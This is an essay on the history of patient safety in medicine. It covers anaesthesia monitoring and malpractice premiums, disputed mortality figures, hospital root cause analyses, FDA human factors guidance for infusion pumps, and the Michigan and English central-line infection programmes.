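In 1987 a Massachusetts insurer agreed to give anaesthetists a discount if they followed the national standards and used both new instruments where appropriate. Before that, an anaesthetist there paid five times as much for insurance as a doctor in the lowest-risk group. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) reports that by July 1990 anaesthetists paid three times as much. With the discount, a typical annual premium dropped from $24,268 to about $13,800.

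Claims fell too. The Massachusetts insurer had received six to eight claims a year for injuries caused by lack of oxygen. It received six more in the second half of 1987, all involving anaesthetists who had not joined the scheme. In the next 26 months it received only two reports of such injuries. An equipment fault caused one, and in the other the anaesthetist had not used an oximeter.

Eichhorn regards lower premiums as a kind of proof that monitoring made patients safer, since actuaries would not lower them unless risk had fallen. His Harvard colleagues' premiums fell by 66% between 1986 and 1991. But in some places insurers were cutting rates for all doctors at the time, so part of that fall had nothing to do with anaesthesia. The ratio of anaesthetists' premiums to other doctors' is a better guide, and it also fell, from five to three, at Harvard's insurer, according to Pierce in *Anesthesiologists'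 Malpractice Premiums Declining*. Discounts for following guidelines cannot explain all of the improvement, because claims also declined at a Colorado insurer that issued guidelines without requiring compliance or offering a discount for it.

### How far deaths fell

The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, made anaesthesia famous as a model of safety in 1999. It reported that deaths had fallen from 2 per 10,000 anaesthetics in the 1980s to about 1 in 200,000 or 300,000, an improvement of at least fortyfold. In *Anesthesia safety*, Lagasse (2002) reviewed the studies published since 1966 and found too little evidence for such a decline. He judged that the death rate had stayed fairly stable for decades.

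Lagasse also reported his own figures from two hospital networks, where committees of anaesthetists reviewed every death within two days of a procedure from 1992 to 1999. They judged that an anaesthetist's error had contributed to 14 deaths in about 184,000 anaesthetics, or one in 13,000. This rate was roughly fifteen times the one the Institute of Medicine had given for the same decade.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counted. Only one of the studies Lagasse found had a rate as low as one in 200,000, and it counted only deaths due to the anaesthetic alone among fairly healthy patients. It was evidently Eichhorn's study of about a million patients at the Harvard hospitals. The Institute of Medicine seems to have compared a broad count of deaths in the 1980s with a narrower count later, which would make the improvement look much larger than it was.

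ECRI's *Studies Show Dramatic Improvement in Surgery- and Anesthesia-Related Mortality* (2012) summarises a larger review from that year, which gave a more favourable picture than Lagasse's. The review combined 87 studies from around the world and found that deaths related to anaesthesia fell by more than 90% over several decades, even though patients were getting sicker.

| Estimate | Deaths counted | Deaths per million |
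|---|---|---|
| Institute of Medicine, 1980s | Related to anaesthesia | 200 |
| Institute of Medicine, late 1990s | Apparently due to anaesthesia alone, in fairly healthy patients | 3 to 5 |
| Lagasse, 1992–1999 | An anaesthetist's error contributed | 76 |
| ECRI, 1990s and 2000s | Related to anaesthesia | 34 |

Anaesthesia probably became much safer, though not by as much as the famous figures suggest. It is even less certain how much of this was due to the monitoring standards, because drugs, training and hospital care improved over the same decades. Eichhorn reviewed the Harvard accidents and concluded that the new monitoring would have prevented most of them, and a later count showed that catastrophic accidents had fallen more than fivefold. But he had helped to write the standards, and it is easier to see how an accident could have been prevented once you know how it ended.

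### The trials of pulse oximetry

Eichhorn writes that everyone soon realised there could never be a randomised trial of the whole monitoring package. It would have needed enormous numbers of patients, and leaving some of them unmonitored would have been unethical. Danish anaesthetists nevertheless ran a randomised trial of pulse oximetry, assigning 20,802 surgical patients to have an oximeter or not, both in the operating theatre and in the recovery room.

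Staff with an oximeter diagnosed low blood oxygen 19 times as often, and gave more oxygen and changed other treatment in response. During the operation, 12 of their patients showed signs that the heart muscle was short of blood, against 26 in the other group. But 10% of the patients with an oximeter had complications afterwards, compared with 9.4% of those without, and the same number died in each group. Even so, 80% of the anaesthetists felt more secure with the device.

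Cochrane's *Does monitoring oxygen level with a pulse oximeter during and after surgery* reviewed this trial and four smaller ones. The trials differed too much for their results to be pooled, and the review found no evidence that oximeters improve patients' outcomes. It added that all the trials took place in rich countries with good care, and that oximeters might matter more elsewhere.

The trials were large enough to detect an effect on ordinary complications, so these results are evidence against the idea that oximeters prevent them. We can learn little from them about the rare disasters that the standards were meant to stop. At Lagasse's rate of one death in 13,000, we would expect anaesthetists' errors to cause fewer than one death among the roughly 10,000 patients without an oximeter, so the trials could not have shown a benefit even from a perfect device. Anaesthetists made the oximeter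 compulsory on the basis of accident reports and an understanding of how patients die, and the trials could neither confirm nor refute that reasoning.

### Why these two fields moved early

Respected insiders led the change in anaesthesia. Pierce was president of the national society, Kitz ran a leading department, and Cooper, though an engineer, was a long-standing colleague. When a history of the Harvard standards gave most of the credit to the insurer, Cooper replied in *CRICO's Patient Safety Leadership* that the heads of the anaesthesia departments had made the standards possible. Airlines learned something similar when pilots objected to a course modelled on management seminars and took more readily to one about flying. But insiders also need specialists, because the pilots who now write courses without them have the standing to persuade their colleagues but may lack the expertise to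 teach them well.

The people who could prevent failures were also harmed by them. Perrow expected airlines to care about human factors because they lose customers after crashes, and pilots have a further reason to care because their own lives are at risk. Anaesthetists paid for one another's accidents through their insurance premiums, unlike the naval designers who never heard about the boilers. But financial incentives were not enough by themselves. Several other specialties in Massachusetts also asked for discounts in return for safety measures, and the insurer accepted only the anaesthetists.

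Aviation and anaesthesia both changed equipment as well as behaviour. Anaesthetists got alarms, analysers and connectors that would not fit the wrong gas. Crew resource management is mostly training, which is usually a weak fix, but crews practised it in realistic simulators, and some airlines wrote the new habits into their checklists. Crews also flew aircraft whose makers had been removing hazards such as identical flap and landing-gear controls since the 1940s.

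Neither field has fully adopted human factors. Kelly (2023), in *Human factors in anaesthesia*, points out that other hazardous industries build human factors into every part of their organisations, and that anaesthesia could do the same. Anaesthesia still depends on people performing exceptionally well under pressure, which they cannot always do.

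## Hospitals and medical device makers after 1999

American anaesthetists had been working on safety for about fifteen years before the rest of medicine came under public pressure to do the same. In late November 1999 television news programmes leaked an Institute of Medicine report, *To Err Is Human*, which estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year in the United States. The news reached more than 100 million people within a week, according to Hopkins Medicine's *Catch and Correct* (2020).

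After 1999, hospitals and medical device makers both turned to human factors. Hospitals adopted the field's vocabulary and some of its tools but hired few of its specialists. Device makers hired many more. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medical device can be sold, had begun asking them for evidence that people could use their products safely.

### The report and the surgeon behind its argument

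The estimates of deaths came from older research. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) reports results from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, a review of 30,121 patient records from 51 hospitals in New York State. Adverse events, meaning injuries caused by medical care rather than by the illness, occurred in 3.7% of hospital stays in 1984. In a companion paper, Leape, Brennan and Laird (1991) identified errors in the patient's management in 58% of those events. The Institute's staff calculated the figure of 98,000 by applying the New York results to the number of Americans hospitalized in the late 1990s. The lower figure came from a similar study in Colorado and Utah.

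Hardly anyone reacted when the Harvard papers appeared. Lucian Leape, a surgeon on the team, then studied the psychology of error, some of which grew out of research on Three Mile Island. In 1994 he explained this work to doctors in a medical journal. In 1998 he joined the Institute's committee on the quality of care.

The committee asked journalists how to get the public to care about bad medicine, and they advised a simple story with a victim and a villain. The committee chose defective systems as the villain. This choice followed human factors teaching and was also good tactics, because doctors had become defensive about criticism of their work and might listen more readily to criticism of the system around them.

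*To Err Is Human* called for hospitals to halve medical errors within five years. It recommended a federal centre for patient safety, compulsory reporting of the most serious injuries, voluntary reporting of lesser ones, and FDA action on drug names and packages that people confuse. Leape argued for a stronger body, a medical counterpart to the Federal Aviation Administration, but the rest of the committee would not support it. President Clinton took up the report's goal and its message that harm comes from bad systems rather than bad people.

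### How clinicians took over the subject

According to *Still Not Safe* (2019), by the emergency physician Robert Wears and the organisational scholar Kathleen Sutcliffe, the safety sciences were influential only briefly after that. The book describes patient safety before 1999 as the cause of a small group of believers, in which outsiders had a real place. Leape and the psychologist James Reason gave the main speeches at the first large conference on medical error, in 1996, and scientists from outside medicine contributed substantially to a second, larger conference. After the report came out, governments wanted programmes quickly, and the programmes crowded the scientists out. In an interview for *‘Still Not Safe’ Book Details Patient Safety’s Failure to Take Off*, Sutcliffe said that clinicians soon dominated the field "to the exclusion of psychologists, organizational and social scientists,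 and engineers".

Professional jurisdiction helps explain how this could happen without anyone planning it. The sociologist Andrew Abbott, who developed the idea in the 1980s, divided professional work into diagnosing a problem, reasoning about it and treating it. Whoever diagnoses the problem is better placed to claim the rest of the work. When a pump gives a patient ten times the intended dose, an engineer has a good claim to investigate if people see the event as an equipment hazard, but a doctor or nurse has the better claim if they see it as a medical error, because only a clinician can say what the right care would have been.

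Wears and Sutcliffe trace a shift in language from "harm" to "error". Of the four main papers from the Harvard study, only Leape's reframed the problem as "error", but that became the usual word. It suited people who wanted different things from an investigation. They could use it to explain what had happened, suggest that someone could prevent it, identify a person who had broken a rule, or give a reason for the suffering.

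Ordinary doctors gained little from this. A chapter of the book, *Rationalizing Healthcare*, describes how hospitals moved during the twentieth century from the judgement of individual doctors towards management by standard procedures. Clinician-managers, the doctors and nurses who run departments and programmes, benefited. They took some control from their bedside colleagues while keeping it within the health professions. Safety programmes gave them more to standardise, which they could do without a psychologist, who might have identified one of their own procedures as the hazard.

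Britain followed a similar pattern. *The Moment of Patient Safety* describes how scandals in the National Health Service let politicians, patients' groups and reform-minded doctors challenge old habits. The state extended its regulation of medicine, and injuries stopped being a private matter for clinicians. Doctors lost some jurisdiction to the state and to managers, rather than to engineers. *Disturbing the Doxa of Patient Safety* is harsher, arguing that talk about "the system" conceals the power that managers and senior professionals still have, while hospitals continue to shame people who make mistakes and sometimes people who try to prevent them.

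Leape's career complicates this story, because he brought the psychology of error into medicine as a clinician, and doctors read his work partly because he was a surgeon. Many doctors still took offence at *To Err Is Human*, and some published papers disputing the number of deaths. If they reacted like this to a report that their colleagues had helped to write, psychologists and engineers would hardly have got further alone. Wears and Sutcliffe can accept most of this. They credit the progress in anaesthesia to engineers supported by leading doctors, and they complain that the rest of medicine dropped the engineers and left the work to doctors.

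Their thesis is an interpretation of history, and more ordinary explanations are possible. For instance, research money for hospitals tends to go to medical schools, which employ mostly clinicians. If the thesis is right, we would expect hospitals that investigate an injury to favour remedies such as training over redesign, and to employ few safety scientists. Others have studied both predictions.

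### What hospital investigations recommend

When a patient unexpectedly dies or is seriously injured, most American hospitals carry out a root cause analysis. A hospital team reconstructs what happened, looks for the underlying causes and proposes changes. The method came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. According to *Team experiences of the root cause analysis process after a sentinel event*, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, introduced it to health care in 1996. In 1997, the commission made it compulsory after the most serious events.

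For *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (2017), Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues read all 302 analyses that a large teaching hospital in New York State produced from 2001 to 2008. A typical team had six to eight members, including a quality officer and senior doctors and nurses from the departments involved. It met once or twice and finished within 30 to 60 days.

In 196 of the 302 cases, the team proposed no solution. The other 106 analyses averaged 4.7 proposals each, which matches the total of 499 proposals in the paper's text but not the 731 in its abstract. Training made up 20% of the proposals, process changes 19.6%, and reminders of existing policy 15.2%. Relatively few proposals would have changed a design to remove a hazard.

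In one case, surgeons left a sponge inside a patient. The team reviewing the case decided that the hospital's policy for counting sponges was "effective as written despite this occurrence", blamed human error, and proposed to re-emphasise the policy at staff meetings. In another case, two patients on a ward had the same surname and staff sent the wrong one for a lung scan, so managers reminded them how to identify patients. A strong fix for the sponge problem might be to tag sponges so that a scanner can detect them even when someone miscounts.

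Some proposals were stronger. After a patient stopped breathing on the way to a scan, the hospital wrote a procedure for deciding whether an intensive care patient was stable enough to travel. The procedure changes how staff make that decision, though it still relies on them to follow it.

The hospital continued to leave objects inside patients throughout the eight years, although it analysed every case. This does not prove that the remedies failed, because surgeons there performed about 35,000 operations a year and nobody knows how often they would have left something behind without the extra reminders. The study also covers only one hospital, and Wears co-wrote it, so it is not independent support for his book. However, a separate review of public hospitals in Hong Kong found an even stronger preference for weak fixes, with training and education making up 61% of recommendations.

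Besides professional jurisdiction, another possible reason is a lack of money and authority. Like Roscoe's managers in aviation, a team of senior nurses and doctors with a deadline can order a training session on its own but cannot redesign the equipment. It probably cannot pay for new equipment either. Adding a human factors engineer would probably help the team describe the hazard better, but the team would still need someone with the money and authority to remove it.

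In 2015 the National Patient Safety Foundation, an American charity, tried to improve root cause analysis. Many organisations were dissatisfied with its results, according to PSQH's *Report from NPSF Revitalizes Root Cause Analysis*. The foundation's panel, whose co-chair was both a doctor and an engineer, renamed the method "Root Cause Analysis and Action" to make clear that the analysis should lead to action. In 2026 *Investigating the investigations*, a study of Australian health leaders, still described root cause analysis as the main and most widely used approach, both internationally and in Australia's public hospitals.

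### Courses without specialists

Hospitals also employ few safety scientists. In *Frontiers in human factors*, Catchpole, Bowie and colleagues (2020) explain this as a circular problem. Managers have a limited idea of what a human factors specialist could do, so they see no business case and create no posts. Without posts, specialists get no daily experience of how staff really work, which differs from the written procedures. Without that experience, their help has not always been effective, so they have little evidence for a business case.

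Hospitals have filled the gap with courses and tools. They often teach crew resource management, for example, without the organisational support and engineering that made it work in aviation. Few of the clinicians and administrators who practise human factors in hospitals have any formal qualification in it. Catchpole and colleagues still think clinicians should use the tools as a start, provided they can call on someone with deeper knowledge.

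The missing business case is a difficulty, but it can't be the whole explanation. The accidents a specialist prevents are hard to count, yet in the same years hospitals hired many quality improvement and patient safety staff, and the return on their salaries is no easier to calculate. Most of these staff had no qualification in their subject, according to Catchpole and colleagues. Jurisdiction seems to explain the difference better, since hospitals could fill these jobs from their own professions.

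Cafazzo, Sellen and Norman (2021), in *Defending Against Medical Error*, describe a hospital system that had an expert close at hand. In 2015 the hospitals of the University of California, San Diego, received so many patient complaints that they made one of their physicians "Chief Experience Officer". Don Norman, a well-known authority on design and human error at the university, tried to persuade him that patients would not have a good experience while the staff were having a miserable one. The officer answered that his job was to look after the patients' needs. The hospitals put up big signs and gave nurses new training, which included telling them to talk less because it annoyed patients. Everyone had to attend presentations about poor care. Norman attended too, but nobody asked for his opinion. This is Norman's account, and the officer might tell it differently.

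When an expert finds a design fault at one hospital, other hospitals may not hear about it. John Senders, an engineer who had studied human error for decades, helped to investigate a death at one hospital after a mix-up over a blood transfusion, and found that a holder for identity cards was defective. When he went into another hospital, in Toronto, for heart surgery in 2002, his own identity card was in the same kind of holder.

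Catchpole and colleagues report that some hospitals in the United States, Canada, Australia, Britain and Portugal have hired embedded specialists. When COVID-19 arrived, these specialists designed icons to guide staff through putting on and taking off protective equipment, wrote checklists for daily briefings, and planned how to move infected patients through the building. In most cases they had to insert themselves into the work, but their colleagues valued them once they had. Catchpole and colleagues, who are specialists in the field themselves, do not measure how much this work affected patients.

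### Whether patients became safer

Wears and Sutcliffe call patient safety a reform movement "becalmed". The research on harm to patients gives a less consistent picture.

*The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023), by the physician David Bates and his colleagues, returned to the Harvard group's question. It found at least one adverse event in 23.6% of a random sample of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. This is more than six times the New York rate for 1984, but differences in method explain part of the increase. Fierce Healthcare notes that the older study used narrower criteria, counting only injuries that prolonged a hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. The later reviewers also searched the records for clues that earlier research had linked to harm, a method that finds more adverse events.

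The comparison depends heavily on the severity threshold. If 58% of the adverse events in New York involved an error, roughly 2% of admissions there had an adverse event involving an error. In Massachusetts, 6.8% of admissions had a preventable adverse event of any severity, but only 1.0% had one that was serious or worse. Comparing all the events would suggest that hospitals became far more dangerous, while comparing only the serious, preventable ones would suggest that they became twice as safe. Neither comparison is sound, because the studies covered different states and defined their categories differently.

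Studies that use one method over several years are more informative. Federal researchers have long checked samples of hospital patients' records for a fixed list of harms, such as infections, falls, pressure sores and bad drug reactions. Becker's Hospital Review's *Preventable medical errors are on the decline* reports that they found 145 harms per 1,000 hospital stays in 2010 and 121 in 2014. A later study, summarised by Healthcare Dive, used the same monitoring system to follow 244,542 patients in 3,156 hospitals up to 2019. The rate fell by about a third or more among patients with heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia or major surgery. Among patients with all other conditions, it stayed at 70 per 1,000 from 2012 to 2019, although the researchers found a modest decline after adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals.

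The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) uses a broader definition of harm. Its *Adverse Events* reports two reviews of Medicare patients, most of whom are over 65. In the first, 27% suffered harm in hospital. In the second, covering October 2018, 25% did, and better care could have prevented 43% of the harm. The inspector general warns against comparing the two figures directly, because both the method and the patients had changed.

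| Study | Patients | Adverse events |
|---|---|---|
| Brennan and colleagues | New York State, 1984 | 3.7% of stays |
| *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* | 11 Massachusetts hospitals, 2018 | 23.6% of stays |
| HHS OIG | Medicare patients, first review | 27% of patients |
| HHS OIG | Medicare patients, October 2018 | 25% of patients |
| Federal monitoring, in Becker's Hospital Review | Hospitalised adults, 2010 to 2014 | From 145 to 121 per 1,000 stays |
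| Federal monitoring, in Healthcare Dive | Heart attack patients, 2010 to 2019 | From 218 to 139 per 1,000 stays |

Not all the evidence suggests that hospitals became safer. Oura and Sajantila (2022), in *A recent two-fold increase in medical adverse event deaths among US inpatients*, used death certificates and found that deaths attributed to adverse events rose by nearly 16% a year from 2014 to 2019, enough to double in five years. Reviewers of hospital records were finding fewer injuries over the same period, so it is hard to believe that hospitals became twice as deadly. Doctors may have become more willing to record adverse events as a cause of death. *Poor quality care in healthcare settings*, which covers rich countries generally, found no significant reduction between 2015 and 2024.

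"Little progress" is therefore too strong for the harms and conditions that the federal researchers tracked, though it may be right for others. The improvement is also weak evidence about the effect of human factors work, because hospitals were running infection programmes in those years and Medicare was changing its payments to reward fewer injuries. Either could have lowered the numbers even in hospitals that employed no safety scientists.

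### Safety bodies in the United States and England

American hospitals still miss much of the harm they are supposed to learn from. In July 2025 HHS OIG reported that hospitals had failed to record half of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Better root cause analysis can't help with unrecorded events. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did record, and made improvements after even fewer. The inspector general had found much the same more than a decade earlier.

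The health department has responded with a national alliance for patient and staff safety, a surveillance system that tracks more kinds of harm, and payment schemes that take safety into account. But the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which got the central role that *To Err Is Human* recommended, has lost standing. In March 2025 the department announced that it would merge the agency into a new Office of Strategy. A coalition has campaigned for a National Patient Safety Board, whose name recalls the federal board that investigates air crashes.

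England already has a national patient safety investigator, which began work in 2017 under Keith Conradi, the former head of Britain's air accident investigations. It became legally independent in October 2023 as the Health Services Safety Investigations Body. It looks for hazards that many hospitals share, like the card holder in Toronto, and does not assign blame. Much like the Wright Field psychologists, it can recommend changes but not require them, although organisations must respond to its recommendations. In July 2025 the government accepted a review's advice to move it into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals. Staff may talk less freely to investigators who work for the inspectorate.

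The National Health Service in England has also stopped expecting a root cause analysis after every serious incident. Under its 2022 framework, hospitals choose the incidents they can learn most from and study the whole system of work around them. Each hospital trust has also had to name at least one patient safety specialist. This could become the post that Catchpole and colleagues want, but it does not require a qualification in human factors, so it could also go to a clinician who has taken a course.

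### Infusion pumps

An infusion pump pushes a drug or fluid into a patient's body at a set rate. A nurse usually programs it by typing numbers, and one extra zero multiplies the dose by ten. Between 2005 and 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with these pumps, some involving deaths, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. The agency concluded in 2010 that many of the problems came from the design. Some pumps had confusing screens, and others had "key bounce", in which the software registered one key press as several, so a nurse who typed 10 might get 100.

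Such reports, like the accounts that Fitts and Jones collected from pilots, cannot show how often a failure happens, and a reported death may have had another cause. Still, manufacturers could not easily blame the problems on careless nurses, because so many hospitals were having similar trouble with similar machines.

### What the FDA asks for, and whether companies must comply

The FDA's main guidance on human factors is *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), which replaced a document from July 2000. The agency published a draft in June 2011, received more than 600 comments, and released the final version four and a half years later, in February 2016 (Moonan, 2016, *Final Device Human Factors Guidance*).

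The FDA published only draft guidance on human factors in 2011, so Catchpole and colleagues are wrong as a matter of law when they write that the agency "mandated" human factors that year. Even the final version has the words "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations" on its cover. However, federal regulations have required manufacturers since the late 1990s to check the designs of most higher-risk devices under real or simulated conditions of use, and manufacturers must satisfy the FDA before they can sell such a device. A company that ignores the guidance breaks no law, but if an FDA reviewer asks for the missing evidence, the sale of the product is delayed.

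Under the guidance, a company should first list the critical tasks, those in which a mistake could seriously harm someone. For a pump, these would include entering the dose and responding to an alarm. The company should then test early versions with users and improve the design. Finally, it should run a validation test on the finished product with at least 15 people from each distinct user group, such as nurses or patients at home.

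The participants get the same training as real users, then some time to forget part of it. They work through the tasks in a realistic setting without help. Observers record each mistake, near miss and difficulty, and afterwards ask the participants why they think it happened. The test has no pass mark, but the company has to explain every serious mistake and show that a design change could not reasonably prevent it. If one could, the company should change the design and test again. The guidance ranks a safer design above a guard or an alarm, and ranks both above a warning or a training course. The teams at the New York hospital usually had the opposite preference.

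A test with 15 users is much more likely to reveal common mistakes than rare ones. If each user has a probability *p* of making a certain mistake, the chance that at least one of the 15 makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>15</sup>. That chance is 79% if one user in ten makes the mistake, but only 14% if one in a hundred does, even though a busy hospital would see the rarer mistake every week. This is one reason the company also has to search for hazards by analysis.

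For years it was unclear which products needed such a test. Brennan (2016), in *Human Factors Review*, reported that the FDA had drafted a list of device types with "clear potential for serious harm" from mistakes in use. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, writes that companies still had trouble telling what the agency wanted, especially when they sought clearance for a device based on its similarity to one already on sale. The agency issued new draft guidance in December 2022 and a final version on 29 May 2026, which it describes as a "risk-based framework" for deciding what evidence a company should submit (FDA, 2026). In August 2026 it also reissued its main guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026), which still consists of recommendations.

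Companies needed people who could plan these tests and defend the results to the FDA's human factors team. Before the agency's demands, research grants paid for most human factors work in health care, and most of the people who did it worked in universities, one project at a time. Catchpole and colleagues say the demands "vastly increased" the number of specialists in the industry. They give no figures, but they know the profession well and had no obvious reason to exaggerate device makers' success in a paper about hospitals.

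It is less clear that pumps became safer. In 2020 Becton Dickinson recalled about 774,000 of its Alaris pumps, mainly because of software errors, after reports of 55 injuries and one death. The company could not resume normal sales until the FDA cleared a corrected version in July 2023. Pumps with dangerous faults were still reaching hospitals long after the agency had begun asking about human factors. But three years of restricted sales also give manufacturers a strong reason to take the agency's questions seriously.

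### Why device makers hired specialists and hospitals did not

Hospitals and device makers both faced outside requirements, so regulation alone does not explain the difference between them. The Joint Commission made root cause analysis compulsory for hospitals in 1997, years before the FDA's draft guidance, and New York State required it too. But a hospital could comply by having its own staff write a report on its own accident. A device maker had to watch strangers try to use its product, then show the results to specialists who could keep it off the market. In terms of the grades of adoption, the people with a say over release worked at the FDA, and companies hired their own specialists partly to deal with them.

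Other differences between device makers and hospitals confound the comparison. Device makers already employed engineers and designed products, so a human factors engineer was a small addition to the team. A hospital, as Catchpole and colleagues put it, "was never purposely engineered". A manufacturer can finish a pump, test it in a room and spread the cost over every pump it sells, while a hospital changes all the time and has to pay for its own specialist. Companies also faced pressure from outside the FDA, because an international standard on the usability of medical devices appeared in 2007 and firms that sold abroad had reason to follow it.

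Professional jurisdiction may also explain some of the difference between hospitals and device makers. Doctors and nurses have a strong claim to decide what counts as good care, but no licensed profession claims the right to decide how a keypad is laid out. So we can't tell from comparing them whether hospitals lacked a strict enough regulator or whether clinicians would have kept the safety specialists out even with one.

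Electronic health records help separate some of these explanations, because engineering companies make them too. To get federal certification, a company had to describe how it designed its software around users and report a usability test. In 2015 Raj Ratwani and colleagues examined the reports of 41 companies with certified products. Fourteen had left out the required description of their design process, and 26 had tested the software on fewer than 15 people, but their products were certified anyway. These companies had engineers, a product they could test in a room, and a written requirement, and many of them still treated human factors as a formality.

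## The surgical checklist and the central-line infection programme

In July 2002 two groups of American doctors disagreed in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) about how much proof hospitals need before they adopt a safety practice. One group wanted to judge safety practices as strictly as drugs, ideally by randomised trials. The other thought hospitals could adopt some practices without a trial, as anaesthetists had done with monitoring. Over the next decade two famous programmes tested both positions: a campaign against infections in intensive care and a checklist for surgical teams. Both programmes reported large improvements at first, but the results were disappointing when other health systems copied them.

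### The 2002 debate in JAMA

The argument began with a government report, *Making Health Care Safer* (Shojania, Duncan and McDonald, eds., 2001). After *To Err Is Human*, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) had asked researchers in California which safety practices had good evidence behind them. The report covered 83 practices and drew on 70 systematic reviews and 293 other studies. According to AHRQ, people ordered or downloaded more than 500,000 copies.

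Narrow clinical measures, such as preventing blood clots after surgery, got the highest ratings. Practices from aviation and other hazardous industries got much lower ones. The chapter *Drawing on Safety Practices from Outside Healthcare* explains that the researchers used studies from other industries as background rather than as a primary source of evidence, which partly accounts for the lower ratings. An airline's experience could give a hospital a reason to try a checklist, but it could do little to raise the checklist's rating.

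In *What Practices Will Most Improve Safety*, Leape, Berwick and Bates (2002) called the report "superb and groundbreaking" but objected to using it as the main guide to action. In their view, a randomised trial was neither necessary nor sufficient for accepting a safety practice. Aviation had become safe through hundreds of small changes to equipment, procedures and training, and hardly anyone had shown that a particular change reduced crashes. They thought hospitals should make reasonable judgements from the best evidence available and accept that some would be wrong.

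In the same issue, Shojania, Duncan and colleagues (2002) defended the stricter approach in *Safe but Sound*. They argued that a practice that seems like common sense may not work, and that even one that works takes money and staff time from something else. Their co-author Robert Wachter was still making this argument six years later, warning in a passage quoted in KevinMD's *Patient safety and the evidence* (2008) that mandating practices on weak evidence wastes scarce resources and "diverts us from better strategies".

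The disagreement is smaller for some practices than for others. A hospital loses almost nothing by removing concentrated potassium, which can stop a patient's heart, from ordinary wards. A computer system for ordering drugs costs a great deal and can introduce new errors, so the case for testing it first is much stronger.

### Infections in Michigan's intensive care units

A central line is a narrow tube that a doctor inserts into a large vein, with its tip near the heart, to give drugs and fluids. It can also let bacteria into the blood. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) estimated in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* that these infections number about 80,000 a year in US intensive care units and cause up to 28,000 deaths.

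Doctors already had good evidence for five steps to prevent central-line infections: washing their hands, cleaning the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, using full sterile gowns and drapes, avoiding the vein in the groin, and removing the line as soon as the patient no longer needs it. Researchers from the California group had recommended most of these steps in 2002, but nobody knew how to get doctors to follow all five every time.

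In Michigan, 108 intensive care units agreed to join the programme, and 103 of them supplied usable data. They contained 85% of the state's intensive care beds. Each unit chose at least one doctor and one nurse to lead the work, and put everything needed to insert a central line on a single cart. A nurse watched each insertion with a checklist and, except in emergencies, stopped any doctor who skipped a step. The organisers also wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine. At the start, only 19% of the hospitals included it in their central-line kits. Six weeks after the letter, 64% stocked it on their carts.

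Pronovost and his colleagues measured infections per 1,000 catheter-days, where one catheter-day is one patient with a central line for one day. The median unit's rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. The mean, which a few units with very high rates had pulled up, fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. After adjusting for hospital size and type, the researchers estimated a 66% reduction.

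The study had no comparison group, because every unit wanted to take part and to choose its own starting date. Forty-eight units supplied no figures from before the programme. The missing figures probably did not create the result, since infections fell further, by 85%, in the 53 units with complete data. Nobody checked whether doctors followed the five steps. The units were also trying to improve teamwork and prevent pneumonia at the same time, so the study could not show which part of the programme had helped.

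Stronger evidence came later. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) describes a study that compared 95 of the Michigan hospitals with 364 others in the region. Deaths in hospital fell more in the Michigan group, although deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. The paper also cites a trial outside Michigan, about six years after Michigan published its results, that randomly assigned hospital units to the programme. Infections were already falling everywhere, but they fell faster where staff used the programme.

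### Why the Michigan programme worked

Many popular accounts credited the programme's results to a simple checklist. In *Explaining Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011) thought this was a myth, and a dangerous one if it led hospitals to print the checklist and expect the same results. The team, made up of three social scientists and two of the programme's leaders, Pronovost and Christine Goeschel, developed another explanation from the original plans and the leaders' recollections.

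Forty units signed up at first, and others then asked to join because they did not want to be left out. Their staff met at residential workshops of up to 500 people and discussed their difficulties on regular conference calls. At the workshops they heard about Josie King, an eighteen-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also saw how much infection rates varied between units. Many intensive care staff had thought of these infections as a normal consequence of treating very sick people, a view that was hard to maintain when a similar unit had almost none.

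The organisers let each unit write its own checklist as long as it kept the main principles. They told every unit how its infection rate compared with the rest, but did not publish the figures. Although the programme was voluntary, they put pressure on units that fell behind. If a unit failed to send its data, they contacted the hospital's chief executive, and if the data still did not arrive, they asked the unit to withdraw, though no hospital withdrew.

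The largest change was in the relationship between doctors and nurses. Doctors worried about looking stupid in front of colleagues, and nurses did not want their "heads bitten off" for interrupting. The organisers invited nurses to phone them if a doctor refused to stop when interrupted. No nurse did, but some threatened to, and this worked well. A few doctors phoned to complain that the programme was stirring up a revolution among the nurses.

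Dekker and Nyce had objected that telling junior staff to speak up leaves the structure of authority unchanged. In Michigan the nurses had instructions to intervene, strong evidence to cite, and someone outside the hospital to back them. This support makes the checklist a stronger fix than its written items alone suggest. The cart also strengthens it, because a doctor in a hurry no longer had to fetch a missing drape.

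This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. No researchers watched the units during the programme, and two of the people who explained its success had helped run it. They could also have overlooked some of the doctors' and nurses' own reasons for changing.

### The English programme

England's National Patient Safety Agency ran its own version, called Matching Michigan, from 2009 to 2011. Almost every intensive care unit in the country took part. The units joined in four groups at different times, so researchers could compare units already in the programme with units still waiting to join.

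*'Matching Michigan'*, by Bion, Richardson and colleagues, reports that the mean infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, almost exactly the level Michigan had reached. They concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider trend. Each new group of units joined with a rate similar to the one the previous group had reached after its training. The fall did not speed up after units were trained, and infections that patients had caught before they reached intensive care declined just as quickly. With only the before and after figures, the organisers could have announced a 60% reduction as the programme's result.

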